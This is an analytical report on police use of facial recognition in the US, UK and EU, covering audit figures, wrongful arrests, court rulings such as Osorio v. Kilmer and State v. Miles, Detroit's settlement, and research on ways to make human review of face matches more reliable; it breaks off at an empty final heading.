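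The best count of facial recognition searches in the United States covers federal agencies. *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined seven law enforcement agencies that used outside face search services between October 2019 and March 2022. None required training at first. Staff at the six agencies with usable data ran about 60,000 searches before any training requirement applied. EFF, a digital rights group, puts the total for the period at 63,000 or more and notes that this is a known undercount.

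Only ten of the 196 FBI staff with access to one facial recognition service had completed training in the technology. Officials had told colleagues at the bureau that certain staff had to take the training, but in practice the FBI only recommended it. The training covers what GAO describes as the basics: how the technology works, which photos are suitable and how to interpret the results.

GAO's figures show that thousands of searches took place without the informed human review that the lead-only rule depends on. GAO examined training and privacy rules, not whether the matches were right, so its figures do not show that untrained staff caused wrongful arrests.

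Agencies have since acted on seven of GAO's ten recommendations. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023. Homeland Security Investigations, which investigates cross-border crime, introduced a process in June 2024 to ensure that only trained staff can open a Clearview account. Customs and Border Protection let its two services expire. The other three recommendations concern privacy requirements, and the two addressed to the Justice Department were still open in January 2026.

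Some agencies have not known which facial recognition systems their staff were using, which makes the searches hard to supervise. During an earlier GAO inquiry, one agency said it did not use privately built systems, then polled its employees and learned that they had run more than 1,000 searches on them, according to *Federal agencies facial recognition report privacy security oversight*. GAO (2021) recommended that agencies track the outside systems their staff use and assess the risks. By March 2026, the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had still not assessed those risks, including the risk of inaccurate results.

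Immigration agents may now be abandoning the lead-only rule. They use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people in the street and search government databases that hold more than 1.2 billion face images, according to Bloomberg's *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026). Jay Stanley of the ACLU quotes Congressman Bennie Thompson, who says officials told him that a match is a "definitive" determination of a person's status and that an officer may ignore a birth certificate. Thompson's account is secondhand and doesn't establish how agents behave. But under such a policy, officers would be instructed to trust the software over identity documents, as the officers who arrested Killinger in Reno did when they disregarded his identity card.

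### The case that errors are rare

Police can point to many successes. They credit face searches with helping to identify people who attacked the US Capitol in January 2021, an investigation that led to more than 1,200 convictions. The Post reports that investigators also gathered phone location data, social media posts and other evidence, so the case shows the lead-only rule working as intended. By late 2025, police in London had charged or cautioned more than 1,000 of the about 1,400 people arrested through live facial recognition.

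Known errors look few compared with the number of searches. British forces search the Police National Database an estimated 300,000 times a year, and if more than a handful of wrongful arrests had come to light, they would have attracted wide attention. The seventeen known American cases accumulated over several years, and thousands of American departments may use the software.

Defenders of the technology add that police cause the wrongful arrests. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* summarises the Post's findings as showing that facial recognition "doesn’t arrest people, police do". The arrest of Jason Vernau in Miami in 2024 supports this view better than any other case. The software identified him correctly, so even a perfect algorithm and a perfect face examiner would not have prevented the arrest. A bank investigator had sent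 police footage of the wrong customer. Vernau had cashed a legitimate cheque on the day of a fraud, and police did not check the time of the transaction.

This argument is right about the immediate cause, but it does not justify the lead-only rule. Police defend using fallible software by saying that people will check its results. If people often fail to check them, the process is unsafe even when a person is responsible for each mistake. Counting solved crimes doesn't settle the matter either, because ordinary police work would have solved some of them without a facial recognition search.

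The available figures also measure different things. A dash in the table means that the source of the search or scan total did not give that count.

| Use | Searches or faces scanned | Arrests | Known errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| London live cameras, September 2024 to September 2025 | – | 962 | 10 false alerts |
| Croydon pilot | Over 470,000 people | 173 | – |
| British Transport Police trial | Over 500,000 faces | None directly | 1 false match |
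| Police National Database | About 25,000 searches a month | – | – |
| Six US federal agencies, before training requirements | About 60,000 searches | – | – |

The table gives arrests and errors only for live cameras, not for the kind of search behind most of the known wrongful arrests. The NYPD's statement that it has never arrested anyone solely on a match means that detectives always had some other evidence, but it doesn't establish whether they had the right person.

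### What the records leave out

Many defendants never learn that police ran a facial recognition search. When the Post published its investigation, only seven states had laws that explicitly required police or prosecutors to disclose one. In many of the cases the Post reviewed, the complaint said only that the suspect "has been identified". Biometric Update's *Police use FRT in exactly the ways critics fear*, which covers an earlier Post story, reports that officers often chose wording intended to hide the software's role. A researcher reading such a file can't tell that police ran a search, and so can't count it.

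Guilty pleas can also hide errors, because nobody then tests the match in court. The prospect of months in jail before a trial encourages such pleas. Christopher Gatlin spent 16 months in jail, partly because he had cut off an ankle monitor, before prosecutors dropped the charges.

Dropped charges are also ambiguous, because prosecutors may drop a case when the suspect is innocent, a witness has disappeared or a judge has excluded evidence. Identifying the cases that began with a false match requires going back to the original search. The Post's investigation was the first to report Gatlin's arrest in 2021 and Vernau's in 2024, which raised the newspaper's count of known wrongful arrests from six to eight. A single investigation is very unlikely to have found every remaining case.

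The rate that matters is the number of innocent people arrested after a face search divided by all arrests after a face search. Call the second number A. If K wrongful arrests are publicly known, and they are a fraction d of all those that happened, then

wrongful arrest rate = K / (d × A).

At least 17 wrongful arrests in the United States are known to have begun with a false facial recognition match, but nobody knows what share of such arrests become public or how many arrests police have made after face searches. The wrongful arrest rate could therefore vary widely, as two hypothetical cases show. If police had made 10,000 arrests after face searches and every wrongful one had become public, the rate would be 0.17%. If they had made 2,000 and only one wrongful arrest in 20 had become public, it would be 17%. Existing records do not show which case is closer to the truth.

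Data are missing on how often detectives go on to find other evidence after a facial recognition match. Laboratory tests can't supply this rate, even with real surveillance stills and human reviewers.

A department could estimate its own rate by logging every search, including those that led nowhere, and having outsiders reinvestigate a random sample of the arrests that followed. The reviewers would need evidence that does not depend on the face, such as phone records or DNA, because a conviction may rest on the same mistaken match. Some cases would have no such evidence, so even a careful audit would produce a range rather than a single figure.

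## What courts and written rules require, and what followed

Most written rules on police face searches say that a match is only a lead, but they differ in what they require people to do with it. The table groups the main requirements by who must carry them out.

| Requirement | Who has to act | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warn that a match is only a lead | The company or unit that returns the match | Clearview AI's disclaimer |
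| Find independent corroboration before an arrest | The detective | Maryland's 2024 law |
| Hold no line-up because of a match alone | The detective | Detroit's 2024 settlement |
| Have two people verify the match | Reviewers | Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act |
| Give the judge a full account of the identification | The detective applying for a warrant | The ruling in *Osorio v. Kilmer* |
| Tell the defence about the search | Prosecutors | The ruling in *State v. Miles* |

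### Warnings without consequences

A department can easily adopt a warning about facial recognition matches because it adds no work to an investigation. The Kentucky League of Cities (2025) offers the state's police departments a template policy under which facial recognition "does not by itself establish probable cause" for an arrest or a search warrant. This statement does not specify what further evidence an officer would need.

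An officer who ignores a policy that treats a match only as a lead may face discipline, but the breach does not in itself violate the US Constitution. Someone suing over a wrongful arrest generally has to show that police lacked probable cause, regardless of department policy. Police in Florence, Kentucky, had a lead-only policy, but the Washington Post found that they had made four arrests without independent evidence. A lawsuit against one of the city's detectives has tested what the Constitution requires.

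### Osorio v. Kilmer

After someone tried to cash a fraudulent cheque at a bank, Detective Ryan Kilmer of the Florence police used facial recognition to identify the suspect as Alain Vizcay Osorio, and a judge issued a warrant. Police arrested Osorio in 2024, according to ID Tech, and he went to jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges the next year, after he showed that he had not been at the bank when the cheque was presented.

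Osorio sued Kilmer for false arrest and malicious prosecution. He says in his complaint that, under the department's policy, a match is a lead and cannot establish a suspect's identity. He alleges that Kilmer relied on the match alone and did not properly verify the identification.

Kilmer denies wrongdoing and asked the court to dismiss the case. He argued that he had not broken any clearly established law and so had qualified immunity, which protects officials from paying damages unless they violated a constitutional right that was already clear at the time. This could easily have protected a detective in 2024, when few courts had considered face matches.

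The Fourth Amendment allows warrants only on probable cause, and Luckett (2025) reviews how that rule applies to new technology. On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the case. He ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", and that Kilmer did not have qualified immunity at this stage.

The warrant did not protect Kilmer either. A warrant normally protects the officer who obtained it, because a judge has approved the arrest. But under *Franks v. Delaware*, a 1978 Supreme Court decision, the officer can lose that protection by misleading the judge deliberately or recklessly. Courts correct the false statements, and most also add the missing facts, then decide whether the application would still have shown probable cause. Meredith saw "good reason" to believe that no warrant would have been issued if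 Kilmer had "painted a full picture" of how he identified Osorio.

A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual claims are true, so nobody has yet established that Kilmer had only the match or that he misled anyone. He may be able to show that he did more. He can claim immunity again after the two sides exchange evidence, and the law generally lets an officer appeal immediately on the legal question. The ruling does not bind other judges, but lawyers in similar cases can cite it.

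It also leaves open how much corroboration is enough. If Kilmer had compared the two faces himself, or shown Osorio's photo to a bank clerk, the case would have been harder to decide.

### When a line-up counts as corroboration

Porcha Woodruff's case shows how much a line-up can matter in court. Detroit police arrested her for a carjacking after a face search and a line-up in which the victim picked her photo. A judge dismissed her lawsuit (Ed White, Associated Press, *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police*).

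Michigan and Kentucky are in the same federal appeals circuit, so the two judges had to follow the same precedents. Those precedents let police treat an eyewitness identification as probable cause unless they have an apparent reason to think the witness is lying or mistaken. Woodruff had to overcome such an identification, while Osorio alleges that the detective had only the match.

The ACLU (2024) argued in a brief supporting Woodruff that a witness identification based solely on a face search is inherently suggestive. That argument fits the evidence on line-ups, but judges who accepted it would have to treat the face search itself as a reason to doubt the witness. This would considerably change how they usually assess probable cause.

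If courts continue to accept such line-ups, a rule against arrests based on a match alone could give detectives who want to avoid being sued more reason to hold a line-up than to check an alibi, even though the alibi is often better evidence.

### How state laws differ

Several states have put the lead-only rule into law. Alabama's 2022 law bars police from using a match as the only basis for an arrest or for probable cause. Washington's 2020 law and Colorado's 2022 law set a similar limit on probable cause and require disclosure to defendants before trial. In Indiana, the lead-only condition comes from the state fusion centre's privacy policy.

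Maryland's 2024 law sets a more specific standard for the evidence police need. A match can contribute to probable cause only with additional evidence that police obtained independently, but lawyers could dispute what "independently" means. If a witness who knew nothing of the software picks out the suspect's photo, a prosecutor could call that identification independent, while a defence lawyer could argue that the witness saw the photo only because of the software.

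Virginia took another approach in 2022 by barring officers from using a match in a sworn application to establish probable cause for a warrant, although a defendant may use one as evidence of innocence. Officers therefore need enough other evidence to persuade the judge. If that evidence is a line-up, the judge may read that a witness chose the suspect without learning that the police had first found him with the software. Omitting a weak match can therefore make the line-up look stronger than it is.

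Virginia also requires the software to find the right person at least 98% of the time in a relevant NIST test. That standard measures how often the software misses a person who is in the database, so it doesn't limit wrong candidates when the person searched for isn't in the database.

In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants, according to ID Tech.

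### Telling the judge: Ohio v. Tolbert

In February 2024, Cleveland police were looking for the person who shot Blake Story. Officers watching street cameras saw a man leave an apartment about a block from the scene and walk to a shop, where another camera recorded his face. They thought he looked like the killer. A detective later testified that the two had the same "build, hair style, clothing and walking characteristics", according to Techdirt's *Ohio Judge*.

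Police had the shop picture searched with Clearview AI. According to the ACLU of Ohio's *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief raising concerns about use facial recognition technology*, the search returned several people, and police settled on Qeyeon Tolbert. When they applied for a warrant to search his home, they did not tell the judge about the facial recognition search. There they found a gun that they say was the murder weapon.

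The trial judge excluded the evidence from the search. The judge cited Clearview's disclaimer that results are leads and that investigators must verify identifications independently. Two police employees involved in the search testified that they had never received training in facial recognition.

The software compared photos of the man in the shop, not of the killer, so a correct match would have shown only that the shopper was Tolbert. The link between him and the shooting depended on the officers' impression of his build, hair, clothes and walk. Another reviewer could have confirmed the face match, but that would not have strengthened the link to the shooting.

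If the gun did kill Story, the ruling that excluded it could also keep prosecutors from convicting the right man. Tolbert's lawyers say that police found none of his DNA at the scene, that no witness named him and that his phone was not in the area. But the argument for excluding evidence does not depend on his innocence. Exclusion removes the benefit an officer gets from hiding a weak match and guessing correctly. Lawsuits do little to discourage that officer, because only people whom police wrongly arrest are likely to sue.

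Prosecutors appealed to Ohio's Eighth District Court of Appeals, and the appeal appears to be undecided. In April 2026 the defence lawyers' association NACDL filed a brief supporting the trial judge, arguing that the detective intentionally or recklessly made false statements in the warrant application. That argument would bring the case under the same *Franks* test as Osorio's. An appeals court ruling would carry more weight than the Kentucky ruling.

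### Telling the defence: Arteaga and Miles

Disclosure to the defence comes later, usually after an arrest. The leading cases on it are from New Jersey. Francisco Arteaga was charged with robbery and aggravated assault after facial recognition produced his picture and police used it to identify him. In May 2022 a trial judge refused to make the state hand over information about the software, according to LexBlog's *eDiscovery Implications of Facial Recognition Technology* (2024).

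A state appeals court reversed that decision in June 2023 and ordered prosecutors to produce thirteen items. They included the software's name, its source code and error rates, the original and edited probe images, the candidate list and the analyst's qualifications. The court reasoned that Arteaga could not challenge the identification without knowing how the state had made it.

Judges elsewhere in New Jersey then had to decide whether every defendant should get the same thirteen items. Tybear Miles faced murder and weapons charges over a shooting in Jersey City. A confidential informant had watched surveillance footage and identified two people by their nicknames, and police also used facial recognition (New Jersey Supreme Court, *State v. Tybear Miles*, 2026). The trial court copied the thirteen items from Arteaga's case into its order, according to Appellate Law NJ's *The Last Days of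 June in the Supreme Court* (2026).

In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court upheld part of that order and reversed the rest. It ruled unanimously that prosecutors must disclose the use of facial recognition and provide information about the search. But it rejected a fixed checklist and did not require disclosure of the source code at this stage of the case, as Biometric Update's *NJ Supreme Court upholds police FRT disclosure requirement* also reports.

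This compromise probably hurts defendants less than it appears to. Source code would rarely show why an algorithm confused two particular people, and outsiders can measure an algorithm's error rates without reading it. A candidate list is more useful because it could show a jury that the defendant ranked ninth of 243, or that an analyst passed over someone who looked more like the offender. The edited probe can show whether someone changed the face before the search.

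Lesley (2026), in *In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*, welcomes the ruling and asks what it means for defendants elsewhere. Prosecutors across the United States must hand over evidence that favours the defence, but they might not regard a long candidate list as favourable. Defendants also must know about the search before they can argue over its details.

Disclosure of this kind does little for someone already in jail. Overturning the trial judge's refusal to order it in Arteaga's case took more than a year, while Angela Lipps's ordeal lasted about six months. The rule could still prevent some arrests if detectives take more care because they expect a defence lawyer to read the candidate list, but nobody has measured whether they do.

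### The Detroit settlement

Detroit's rules came out of Robert Williams's lawsuit. The city settled in June 2024, paid him $300,000 and agreed to these terms:

- Police may not arrest someone solely because of a face search, or because of a line-up that directly followed one.
- Police may not hold a line-up solely because of a face search. They first need independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.
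- The department must train officers in the technology's risks, including its higher rate of misidentifying people of colour.
- The department must audit every case since 2017 in which it used facial recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.
- A federal court can enforce the agreement for four years.

The first two terms fix the problem that Woodruff's case exposed. Detectives cannot use a witness's choice as the only evidence supporting a match, and they cannot show the witness the candidate's photo until they have other evidence. Under these rules, police in Williams's own case could not have gone straight from the search to a line-up. They would first have needed evidence such as a phone record, and looking for one might well have cleared him.

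The agreement's weak point is the phrase "independent and reliable evidence". A detective might decide that a suspect's address near the crime scene is enough, although thousands of innocent people may live just as close. The court has the power to enforce the agreement and could correct such decisions, but only if somebody reports a violation to it.

The audit looks for past mistakes, which most rules don't address. It could uncover wrongful arrests that never reached a journalist or a civil rights lawyer. But it covers only cases with an arrest warrant, and the files may not contain enough evidence to show whether the police had the right person.

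The training requirement has less evidence behind it, because earlier research found that training and instructions did not prevent automation bias. Departments may still train officers for legal reasons. According to Burt (2026), in *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training*, the Reno police's liability for an arrest after a casino's false match depends on training. Under US law, a city can be liable for failing to train its officers if it was deliberately indifferent to people's rights. Training can therefore help a city in court even if its officers still trust a false match.

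### Nine searches in a year

Detroit police now use facial recognition far less. Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* gives the following totals.

| Year | Searches |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 136 |
| 2023 | 100 |
| 2024 | 28 |
| 2025 | 9 |

Only one of the nine searches in 2025 produced an investigative lead. All nine were for Black men or boys.

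The settlement probably explains only part of the fall. Searches had already dropped by about a quarter between 2021 and 2023. In August 2023, after Woodruff sued, the police chief announced limits on line-ups that follow a face search. The settlement took effect halfway through 2024, so that year's total includes searches from before and after it.

Running fewer searches protects innocent people even if detectives are no more careful than before. One of the 100 searches in 2023 led to Woodruff's arrest, a known error rate of 1%. At that rate, nine searches a year would lead to a wrongful arrest about once in eleven years.

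The same arithmetic shows why the figures cannot establish that decisions have improved. Police ran 37 searches in 2024 and 2025, and no wrongful arrest from them is publicly known. With an unchanged error rate of 1%, the chance of that would be

0.99^37 = 0.69,

or 69%. Detroit would need about 300 searches without a wrongful arrest to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen below 1%. At nine searches a year, that would take 33 years.

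The single lead from nine searches is equally hard to interpret. Analysts may have become stricter and rejected weak candidates, the stills may have been poor, or the offenders may not have been in the gallery. The share of leads for which detectives found independent evidence before a line-up or an arrest would be a better sign of careful decisions, but with one lead in a year, that share can only be 0% or 100%.

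A low count could also leave out searches that someone else runs. Detroit spent about $2.4 million on facial recognition between 2017 and 2022 and nothing since, partly because it can use the Michigan State Police system. The nine searches may include all searches through that system, but a detective can also receive a name from an outside investigator, as in Kimberlee Williams's case. Detroit's figures do not show that its detectives have received names this way.

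Victoria Camille, a member of the board that oversees the city's police, thinks the low number is good and wants the technology kept as a "last resort". This policy is reasonable if most of the abandoned searches were of little value. But the city's figures don't include the number of unsolved crimes that a search would have solved.

### Two people under European law

Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act bars anyone from acting on a remote biometric identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance without their active involvement, so the rule covers a database search with a camera still.

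The article's next sentence exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum uses from the two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. Police must therefore follow the rule by default, but a government can release them from it by law. Mistakes in these uses can lead to someone being detained. A government could reasonably want an exception for an urgent search for a kidnapped child, but there is less need for one when a detective is trying to identify someone in a week-old still from a shop.

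The Act does not require the second person to be unaware of the first person's answer. According to its preamble, the two may work for the same organisation, one may be the system's operator, and having the system log their separate checks could be enough. A department could probably comply by showing a colleague the chosen candidate and recording a second approval, much as in the NYPD's peer review. The value of that second approval depends on what the colleague has already seen.

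Article 14 of the Act names automation bias and requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of it. Article 26 bars police from making a decision that harms someone legally based solely on the output of a retrospective search. This resembles the American rule against arresting on a match alone and leaves the same question about line-ups open.

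These requirements for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Biometric Update reported that EU negotiators have provisionally agreed to postpone them until 2 December 2027 for uses such as this. Europe therefore has no experience yet from which to judge the two-person rule.

### Britain's planned framework

Britain has no dedicated statute for police facial recognition and relies on general police powers together with data protection, human rights and equality law. In December 2025 the Home Office opened a consultation on a specific legal framework, which would cover retrospective searches as well as live cameras. The consultation closed in February 2026.

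The proposals included an oversight body for police use of biometrics and clearer limits on when police may use such tools. The government expected new legislation to take about two years, so a framework is unlikely to be in force before late 2027. Until then, checks on a match from the Police National Database depend mostly on guidance, and no statute specifies what they must include.

### Do oversight rules legitimise faulty tools?

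Most of these rules assume that people can catch the software's mistakes when told to. The legal scholar Ben Green disputes that assumption in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made entirely by a machine, some require that an official be able to overrule the algorithm, and some require the human contribution to be "meaningful".

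Green first reviews research showing that people generally cannot do what these policies require. They defer to bad advice, overrule good advice, and often cannot tell the two apart. He then argues that the policies do harm because they don't work. A promise of human review makes a questionable tool seem safe enough to adopt, and when the tool fails, the official who used it is blamed instead of the agency that bought it and the company that sold it.

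Departments offered the human check in the lead-only rule as a safeguard without measuring how well it worked, and defenders of the technology blame the detective when that check fails. Vagle (2026), in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability*, raises a related concern about police who rely on systems that have no agency of their own. A court cannot question an algorithm about a decision the way it can question a detective.

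Green wants agencies to bear the burden of proof. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify it and produce evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the algorithm. Few police departments could meet that standard today if their only rule is that a match is an "investigative lead".

The best reply is that Green's evidence applies to some rules much more than others. Most of the research he reviews is about people asked to correct an algorithm's judgement with their own. A rule requiring a second look at two photographs is weak in the same way because it relies on that kind of correction, while phone records or an alibi can be checked without anyone having to compare faces.

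Green could object that detectives often skip such checks, as the Washington Post's survey found. This objection is serious, but it concerns enforcement rather than human ability. A judge can make a detective look for an alibi by excluding evidence or refusing a warrant, but cannot make an analyst see a difference that a blurred still does not show.

Detroit is also a partial counterexample to the claim that oversight rules encourage use, because searches nearly stopped after the city's rules became strict. Those rules forbid police from taking certain steps until they have specific evidence, and a federal court can enforce them. Green's criticism applies more strongly to a policy like the one in Florence, which told detectives not to rely on a match but let them decide whether they had.

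## Which review procedures have been tested, and how they did

Researchers have suggested many ways to make human review of face matches more reliable. They have tested some on faces, usually one pair at a time, and others only on fingerprints, medical decisions or simulated machinery. Nobody appears to have published a trial comparing the number of wrong matches a police face unit made before and after changing its procedure.

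### Hiding scores and shuffling the candidates

Under this procedure, the reviewer sees the candidates in random order, without scores or ranks, so the reviewer doesn't know which face the software ranked highest. Stewart and Kukucka report that some fingerprint examiners want "to remove the score and shuffle the candidate list for comparison".

When Dror and colleagues gave working fingerprint examiners shuffled lists, the examiners still made more wrong matches near the top. Shuffling doesn't stop people from favouring the first items on a list. It only means that those items are no longer always the ones the software ranked highest. If two reviewers get the same faces in different orders, this habit will sometimes lead them to pick different people, and their disagreement is a useful warning.

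The case for hiding scores is weaker, because scores have had little effect on whom people pick and can even help. Mueller and colleagues showed Londoners 160 pairs of faces, only 16 of which showed different people, with the output of a system that judged every pair correctly. One group of 54 saw the system's similarity scores, and another group of 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch". Both groups improved by about the same amount, but people who saw only the verdict leaned further towards "match" and were overconfident on the pairs the system found hardest. People who saw scores relied on the system less when a score was close to the system's threshold. A department that hides the score but still labels the result a "possible match" may therefore be removing the less harmful of the two.

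Hiding the ranking also removes useful information, since with a good photo the right person usually comes first. A reviewer with a shuffled list of 243 faces would have to search all of it, and long lists make people less accurate. Shuffling makes more sense with ten candidates. The evidence for it comes from fingerprint studies, as nobody seems to have compared shuffled and ranked lists of faces.

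### Recording a judgement before seeing the machine's

Linear sequential unmasking gives examiners information in a fixed order, starting with the evidence from the crime. According to *Biased and Biasing* (2025), even information that an examiner needs, such as the suspect's sample, can cause bias by suggesting what to look for in the evidence. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* describes an expanded version that covers all the information in a case, starting with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant.

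In a face search, the steps could be:

1. The analyst studies the probe image alone and records its quality and the features that are visible.
2. The analyst sees the candidates' photos without names, scores or criminal records, and compares them with the features already recorded.
3. The analyst records a conclusion about each candidate and a level of confidence.
4. The analyst sees the scores and ranks, and gives a written reason for any change of mind.
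5. The detective, not the analyst, weighs the candidate's record and the rest of the case.

The first step stops an analyst from seeing a mole in a candidate's photo and then interpreting a blurred patch in the still as the same mole.

Some forensic laboratories already withhold information that examiners don't need for the comparison. *Science, evidence, law, and justice* describes a model by William Thompson in which context that makes examiners readier to declare a match can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. The article also discusses the common objection that context makes decisions more accurate. A man with convictions for similar thefts, for example, may be more likely to be the thief.

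Volunteers tested by Edakoth and colleagues accepted 67% of true matches and 21% of the hardest false ones, so a "yes" was 3.2 times as likely for the offender as for an innocent lookalike. Suppose a criminal record makes a reviewer with the same ability more lenient, lowering the response criterion from 0.18 to −0.20. That reviewer would accept 79% of true matches and 34% of the hardest false ones, and a "yes" would be only 2.4 times as likely for the offender as for the lookalike.

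The best-known test of having people decide before they see a machine's advice comes from outside forensics. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Designs that forced people to think, for example by making them decide first, reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did. Participants liked the most effective designs least, so busy analysts might look for ways around them.

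People can also give up a sound first judgement. *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* reports an experiment on deaths from a single gunshot wound. Participants who had reached a conclusion from the autopsy changed it to fit the other information about the case, and the order of presentation made no difference. The autopsy findings were weak evidence of whether such a death was a suicide or a homicide, much as a poor-quality still image is weak evidence of identity.

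Mueller and colleagues' participants also rated every pair before they saw the system's output. Because all of them did this, the experiment can't show whether it helped. Support for this procedure, called sequential unmasking, therefore comes from other fields. Its most certain benefit may be the written record, which lets a supervisor or defence lawyer see whether an analyst was doubtful before the score appeared.

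### How several examiners repeated the Mayfield error

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. A search of the FBI's database returned 20 candidates, and a print from Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, ranked fourth.

An FBI examiner declared a match. A second examiner verified it and a unit chief reviewed it, both knowing the first examiner's conclusion. In April the Spanish police reported that their own comparison was negative, but the FBI stood by its identification, arrested Mayfield in May and held him for two weeks. An independent examiner appointed by the court agreed with the FBI on the same day the Spanish police attributed the print to Ouhnane Daoud.

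The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2006 and found that the examiners had used circular reasoning. After seeing Mayfield's print, they began to find its features in the unclear print from Madrid. The database search had also produced a print unusually similar to the one from Madrid. The inspector general thought that Mayfield's Muslim faith and his past work for a convicted terrorist had probably made the laboratory slower to reconsider.

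The later examiners added little protection because they started from the same candidate and knew their colleagues' conclusion. The FBI has since moved towards a linear approach, in which examiners analyse and document the crime-scene print before they look at the suspect's. *Biased and Biasing* quotes an account that attributes this change at least partly to the inspector general's findings on circular reasoning. The FBI laboratory also introduced blind verification for some cases.

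### Blind verification

Blind verification is meant to stop a second examiner from simply agreeing with the first. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* reviews past research showing that an earlier answer can sway experts. In one of those experiments, published by Dror and colleagues in 2006, five fingerprint examiners unknowingly re-examined prints they had matched years before. The researchers told them the prints were from the Mayfield error, and four of the five no longer declared a match.

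When comparing faces, Howard's volunteers were swayed about equally by answers attributed to a person and to a computer. That is good evidence for hiding the first answer from the second reviewer, but nobody has tested whether this blind verification reduces wrong matches in police face searches.

Blind second review is easy to do badly. If the second reviewer receives only the chosen candidate, they will know the first reviewer's answer. They need the whole candidate list, in a new order. The unit must also send some lists from which the first reviewer chose no one, because otherwise the second reviewer can infer that a colleague chose someone from every list. These steps take more time than a quick approval.

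Blinding can't make two people's errors fully independent. In Mueller and colleagues' experiments, separate groups gave the same pairs very similar average ratings, with correlations of about 0.9. The ratings correlated less with the software's scores, at only about 0.3 to 0.5. Averages hide differences between individuals, so two reviewers would agree less than the 0.9 figure suggests. Still, a lookalike who fools one careful person is more likely than usual to fool another.

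### Adding known-innocent faces

In the filler-control method, the examiner is given a line-up containing the suspect's sample and fillers that are known not to match. As in a witness line-up, the fillers expose guessing, because an examiner who guesses may pick one. The psychologists Adele Quigley-McBride and Gary Wells have tested the method on fingerprints as a protection against contextual bias, since an examiner who doesn't know which print is the suspect's can't favour it.

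Rath, Rocha and colleagues (2025) compared the filler-control method with the usual method in *Does the Forensic Filler-Control Method Reduce Examiner Overconfidence?* In their first experiment, 347 students each judged fingerprints from eight mock cases. Students using the usual method compared the crime-scene print with one suspect's print, while those using the filler-control method compared it with the suspect's print and three similar but non-matching prints.

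| Outcome | One print | Suspect and three fillers |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent suspect matched | 35.7% | 13.2% |
| Guilty suspect matched | 67.7% | 38.5% |
| Correct "no match" | 64.3% | 26.7% |
| Filler matched when the suspect was innocent | – | 60.1% |

When the suspect was innocent, students using fillers declared about twice as many wrong matches as with the usual method, but more than four-fifths of those were to fillers. A match to the suspect was stronger evidence when fillers were used, because it was 2.9 times as likely for a guilty suspect as for an innocent one, compared with 1.9 times under the usual method. Results were similar with 105 forensic science students.

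The filler method lost many correct matches and made a "no match" less informative. It was also meant to reduce overconfidence, so Rath and colleagues told participants whenever they picked a filler. But participants using fillers were more overconfident in their matches than those using the usual method, and they did not improve as the test went on.

Nobody has tested the method on a face search, and good fillers would be as hard to find for one as they are for a line-up. The method suits a department that would accept losing some leads to avoid following a false one.

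### Training courses

Agencies often treat a course in face comparison as proof of competence. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven courses for police, passport and security staff. All taught facial anatomy and feature-by-feature comparison. Only two referred to research on how often people make mistakes when comparing faces.

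The researchers tested people before and after four of the courses and compared them with people who took unrelated training or courses already shown not to work. Two one-hour online courses did not make 60 students more accurate. A half-day course did not help 204 government staff who already compared faces at work, though 93% of them believed they had improved.

A three-day course for British police staff did slightly better. Its 32 trainees improved to 93% on a standard test with good photographs. But on a test made from casework images, such as a mugshot beside a CCTV still, they scored 72% after the course, compared with 71% for untrained students.

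Training is one of the few remedies that researchers have tested properly on faces, and short courses did not improve accuracy. They could do harm if they still make reviewers more confident. Longer training may work better. Forensic face examiners learn partly from senior colleagues who correct their decisions, and Towler and colleagues cite an experiment in which weaker performers improved after working in pairs with stronger ones. But the examiners' advantage might also come from talent, since people who are good with faces may seek out the job.

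### Choosing people by measured ability

A department can test people on face matching and let only the top scorers review candidate matches, since a job title alone is not enough to identify them. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018) gave 20 difficult pairs of faces to 184 people, including 57 forensic face examiners. Just over half of the examiners scored above the estimated 95th percentile for students. But at least one examiner scored below the typical student, and at least one fingerprint examiner with no training in faces made no errors.

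People can't reliably judge whether they would make good reviewers. Mueller and colleagues found only a weak correlation, 0.34, between how accurate people thought they had been and how accurate they were.

A test for selecting reviewers must include many pairs of different people, because recognising a true match and rejecting a false one are separate skills. Phillips and colleagues used only eight such pairs. A reviewer who wrongly accepts 21% of such pairs would still reject all eight about 15% of the time (0.79^8 = 0.15). With 40 pairs, the chance of rejecting them all would be less than one in 10,000.

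Towler and colleagues found in 2023 that super-recognisers were rather inclined to answer "same person". A unit that selects reviewers by overall accuracy could therefore end up with skilled people who are too ready to find a match.

There is strong evidence, including from tests on candidate lists, that some people are much better than others at matching faces. It has not yet been shown that hiring by test score reduces a police unit's errors. The main drawback of hiring this way is a smaller pool of reviewers, which could slow urgent cases.

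### Averaging independent judgements

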